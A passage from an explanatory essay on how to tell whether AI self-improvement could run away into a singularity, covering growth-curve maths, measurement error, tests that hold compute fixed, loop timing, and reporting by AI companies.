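| Plateau far above humans | Steady or rising for a long time, then falls towards zero | Settles at a minimum | Grows until improvements run out | AI passes experts by a wide margin, then levels off |
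| Plateau near humans | Falls towards zero while AI is still close to expert level | Could go either way | Could be large | AI stops at about the level of the best people |

The last row is vague in two places because a ceiling on ability would not limit speed or the number of copies. A large speed-up is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling near the human level. Progress on tasks without verifiable rewards is better evidence, because people still lead at many of them.

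### How small the differences are

In the basic growth equation, the percentage growth rate is *kA*<sup>*r*−1</sup>, so a tenfold gain in ability multiplies the rate by 10<sup>*r*−1</sup>, which is 1.58 when *r* is 1.2. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is *k*(1 − *A*/*K*), so if the ceiling *K* is 100 times the starting level, a tenfold gain lowers the rate from 0.99*k* to 0.90*k*. The table uses the same *k* as before, which makes ability double every year when *r* is 1.

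| Curve | Years to a tenfold gain | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Growth rate after a fiftyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 2.7 | 58% higher | 119% higher |
| *r* = 1 | 3.3 | the same | the same |
| Logistic, ceiling at 100 times the start | 3.5 | 9% lower | 49% lower |
| *r* = 0.8 | 4.2 | 37% lower | 54% lower |

After a tenfold gain, growth that will stop at 100 times the starting level is only 9% slower than endless exponential growth. If the ceiling were at 1,000 times the start, the difference would be under 1%. A ceiling at 20 times the start would be much easier to detect, because the growth rate would already have fallen by 47%. The curve with *r* at 0.8 has no ceiling and keeps slowing down, but after a fiftyfold gain it is growing at nearly the same rate as the logistic curve with a ceiling at 100 times the start.

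Measurement error can easily hide such differences. Suppose ability doubles in a year, and each measurement, at the start and end of the year, can be off by up to 20%. The measured gain could be anything from 1.33-fold to threefold, so the growth rate could look 58% lower or 58% higher than it is. The higher reading would look the same as the whole effect of raising *r* from 1 to 1.2. Real estimates are no more precise, as METR's wide range for Anthropic's pace shows.

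Rising spending can also make one hypothesis look like another. Suppose a loop has *r* at 0.8, and progress also depends on the square root of the chips and staff that a company adds. If those resources double every year, the growth rate is about 55% higher after a tenfold gain, which is almost exactly what *r* at 1.2 would produce with fixed resources. The leading companies have been adding chips and staff at least that fast.

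In illustrative scenarios from Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a self-improvement loop too weak ever to amplify its own gains still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years compared with no loop. The early arrival of superintelligence would therefore not be enough to show that the loop had run away.

A rise in the share of research done by AI is also ambiguous evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, since research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues think automation might raise research productivity dramatically before progress slows. A few years of acceleration would therefore be compatible with a later plateau.

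### What a finite record cannot show

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Ord shows that even a perfect record of past progress would not be enough to identify a singularity in the mathematical sense, because whether growth would reach infinity depends on the returns at every level of ability, including levels that no system has reached.

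For example, one loop might have an *r* of 1.2 until ability reaches 1,000 times the starting level and 0.8 from then on. Another might do the reverse. Someone who measured both loops only up to that point would wrongly predict a singularity for the first and none for the second. Ord still treats an *r* above 1 as some evidence for a runaway and an *r* below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how *r* is changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

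Values of *r* just above and just below 1 are practically impossible to tell apart. After a tenfold gain, the growth rate is about 2% higher than at the start if *r* is 1.01 and about 2% lower if *r* is 0.99. Yet with the *k* used above, only the first curve becomes infinite, after about 144 years.

A rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is coming either. In Ord's example, ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, ability after *t* months is about e<sup>0.05*t*²</sup> times the starting level. Ability would be about 1,300 times the starting level after a year and more than 3 trillion times after two, but it would still be finite at any given date.

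Researchers who fit singularities to historical data get very different dates. Von Foerster's population formula gave November 2026. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives 2052, plus or minus ten years, based on population and economic data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) discusses an estimate that income per person would become infinite in 2005. That date is close to the 2008 financial crisis, but the paper treats the match as essentially a coincidence.

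The claim that AI will stop near the human level is much easier to refute than the claim that it will stop far above it. A machine that clearly beats the best people at a task has already passed the human-level ceiling for that task, but supporters of a higher ceiling can always place it a little above the best current system.

### Measures that reach infinity

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. Ord shows that the test for a singularity, which is whether a measure becomes infinite by a given date, depends less on the scale. If two measures always grow without limit together, either both become infinite by that date or neither does.

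Some measures can become infinite while ability stays finite. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose an AI agent gets 90% of its steps right and improves by one percentage point a month. At first it makes a mistake every 10 steps on average. After five months it makes one every 20 steps, after nine months one every 100, and after ten months none. The number of steps between mistakes has grown to infinity, exactly following the runaway equation with *r* at 2, although the agent has only improved from 90% to 100% on the same kind of step.

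Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the centre, came from his choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean that a model could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they took. As Ord points out, the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Efficiency can also mislead, because even unlimited computing power might not help a model with work that its developers cannot score. A claim of runaway growth is therefore much more convincing if it rests on several measures, including some that cover different kinds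 of work.

### Progress with compute and staff held fixed

The most direct test of a runaway is to see whether progress speeds up when a company adds no chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it meets this condition. A leading company won't stop buying chips for an experiment, but it could hold one team's staff and compute fixed and let the team use each new model as it arrives.

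The team could try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of efficiency among 14 proposed measures and considers it moderately to highly feasible to collect. One historical baseline is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms made it about 700 times cheaper to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, an early language model, between 2019 and 2026.

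If the team's yearly gain rose to fourfold and then eightfold as the models improved, that would be strong evidence that the loop sustains itself. An unchanged gain would favour steady exponential growth. A shrinking gain, despite much better models, would count against runaway growth. The team would have to test its methods on both large and small models, because some improvements help mainly at one scale.

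A disappointing result at one company would not answer the question for the whole industry. Burtsev shows that companies whose own loops are too weak to amplify gains can form a self-amplifying network if they learn enough from each other. In one of his scenarios, three such companies go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three more secretive companies take 6.1 years, although the strongest of them starts with a loop right at the threshold for amplifying gains. His numbers are assumptions, but they are a good reason to run the test at several companies and to record where each useful idea came from.

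A variation on the test would keep compute the same and change the amount of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a cheaper version of randomly varying the number of human researchers on each team. It could help decide between two conflicting results in Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, labour can readily replace compute, but if experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, labour can hardly replace compute at all. If a team with 100 times as much AI labour progressed only slightly faster, a runaway driven by software alone would look unlikely.

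### Timing the loop

Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Release dates can't replace these reports, because the time between products could be much shorter or longer than the generation time.

Suppose each trip round the loop in Burtsev's model multiplies a gain by 1.5. The gain then grows 2.25-fold in a year if trips take six months, and about fivefold if they take three. Adding researchers can bring a company closer to those rates, but in the model it can't exceed them without shortening the trip.

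If generation time kept falling and each round still achieved as much as before, that would support a runaway. If it stopped falling at, say, two months, a singularity would look much less likely, though growth could still be exponential and very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might avoid part of the wait for a new model by repeatedly improving one they have already trained. Reports should therefore give separate times for new models and for improvements to old ones. Shorter rounds would not help determine whether AI will stop near the human level, since each round could be a quick step towards that limit.

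### New concepts and work that nobody can grade

Jacob Tsimerman's forecast about mathematics suggests testing other fields too, by counting the concepts that experts adopt from AI. Adoption should mean that other people use a concept in their own work years later, without a company's encouragement. Researchers could also repeat the experiment in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, this time with experts in other fields.

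If mathematicians widely adopted concepts that AI had introduced, that would count heavily against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have written. If AI proved thousands more theorems over ten years and mathematicians still found none of its concepts useful, that would support Klainerman's view that AI lacks the creative core of mathematics. It would be only moderate evidence, because people might fail to adopt a concept that was too difficult for them.

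Progress is harder to measure on work that no program can grade, such as the screenplay on Marcus and Brundage's list. If judges can't tell an excellent screenplay from a still better one, their scores will level off even if the writing keeps improving, so a plateau in human ratings is poor evidence that ability has stopped growing.

Evaluators can judge some research decisions by waiting for the outcome. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Evaluators could extend this to longer projects by giving an AI system and a panel of leading researchers equal budgets to fund research, then comparing the results after several years. If the AI's lead grew with each generation of models, that would refute a human ceiling on research judgement, one of the few abilities where such a ceiling could still prevent a runaway.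 If new models kept getting better at code and proofs but never chose better projects than the panel, that would be good evidence for the ceiling, and the self-improvement loop would still depend on people.

### Who would see the results

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some relevant figures, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has said what levels would make it limit automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that researchers at these companies have incentives to emphasise how much AI contributes.

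Chan, Winter and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They want companies to tell governments and auditors how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI, which would help outsiders estimate the returns to research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. Independent groups can estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test leading models before release, but TechCentral points out that this body would not reveal how much of each model the previous one had built.

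Economic statistics are public, but they would probably show an acceleration late. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who searched economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration and concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. Kendiukhov notes that an earlier version of these tests did not distinguish growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date from growth that keeps accelerating. An acceleration could be confined to AI research at first, so normal economic growth next year would be only weak evidence against a runaway inside an AI company. If growth stayed normal for decades after companies had fully automated AI research, that would be strong evidence at least against the idea that automation must transform the world.
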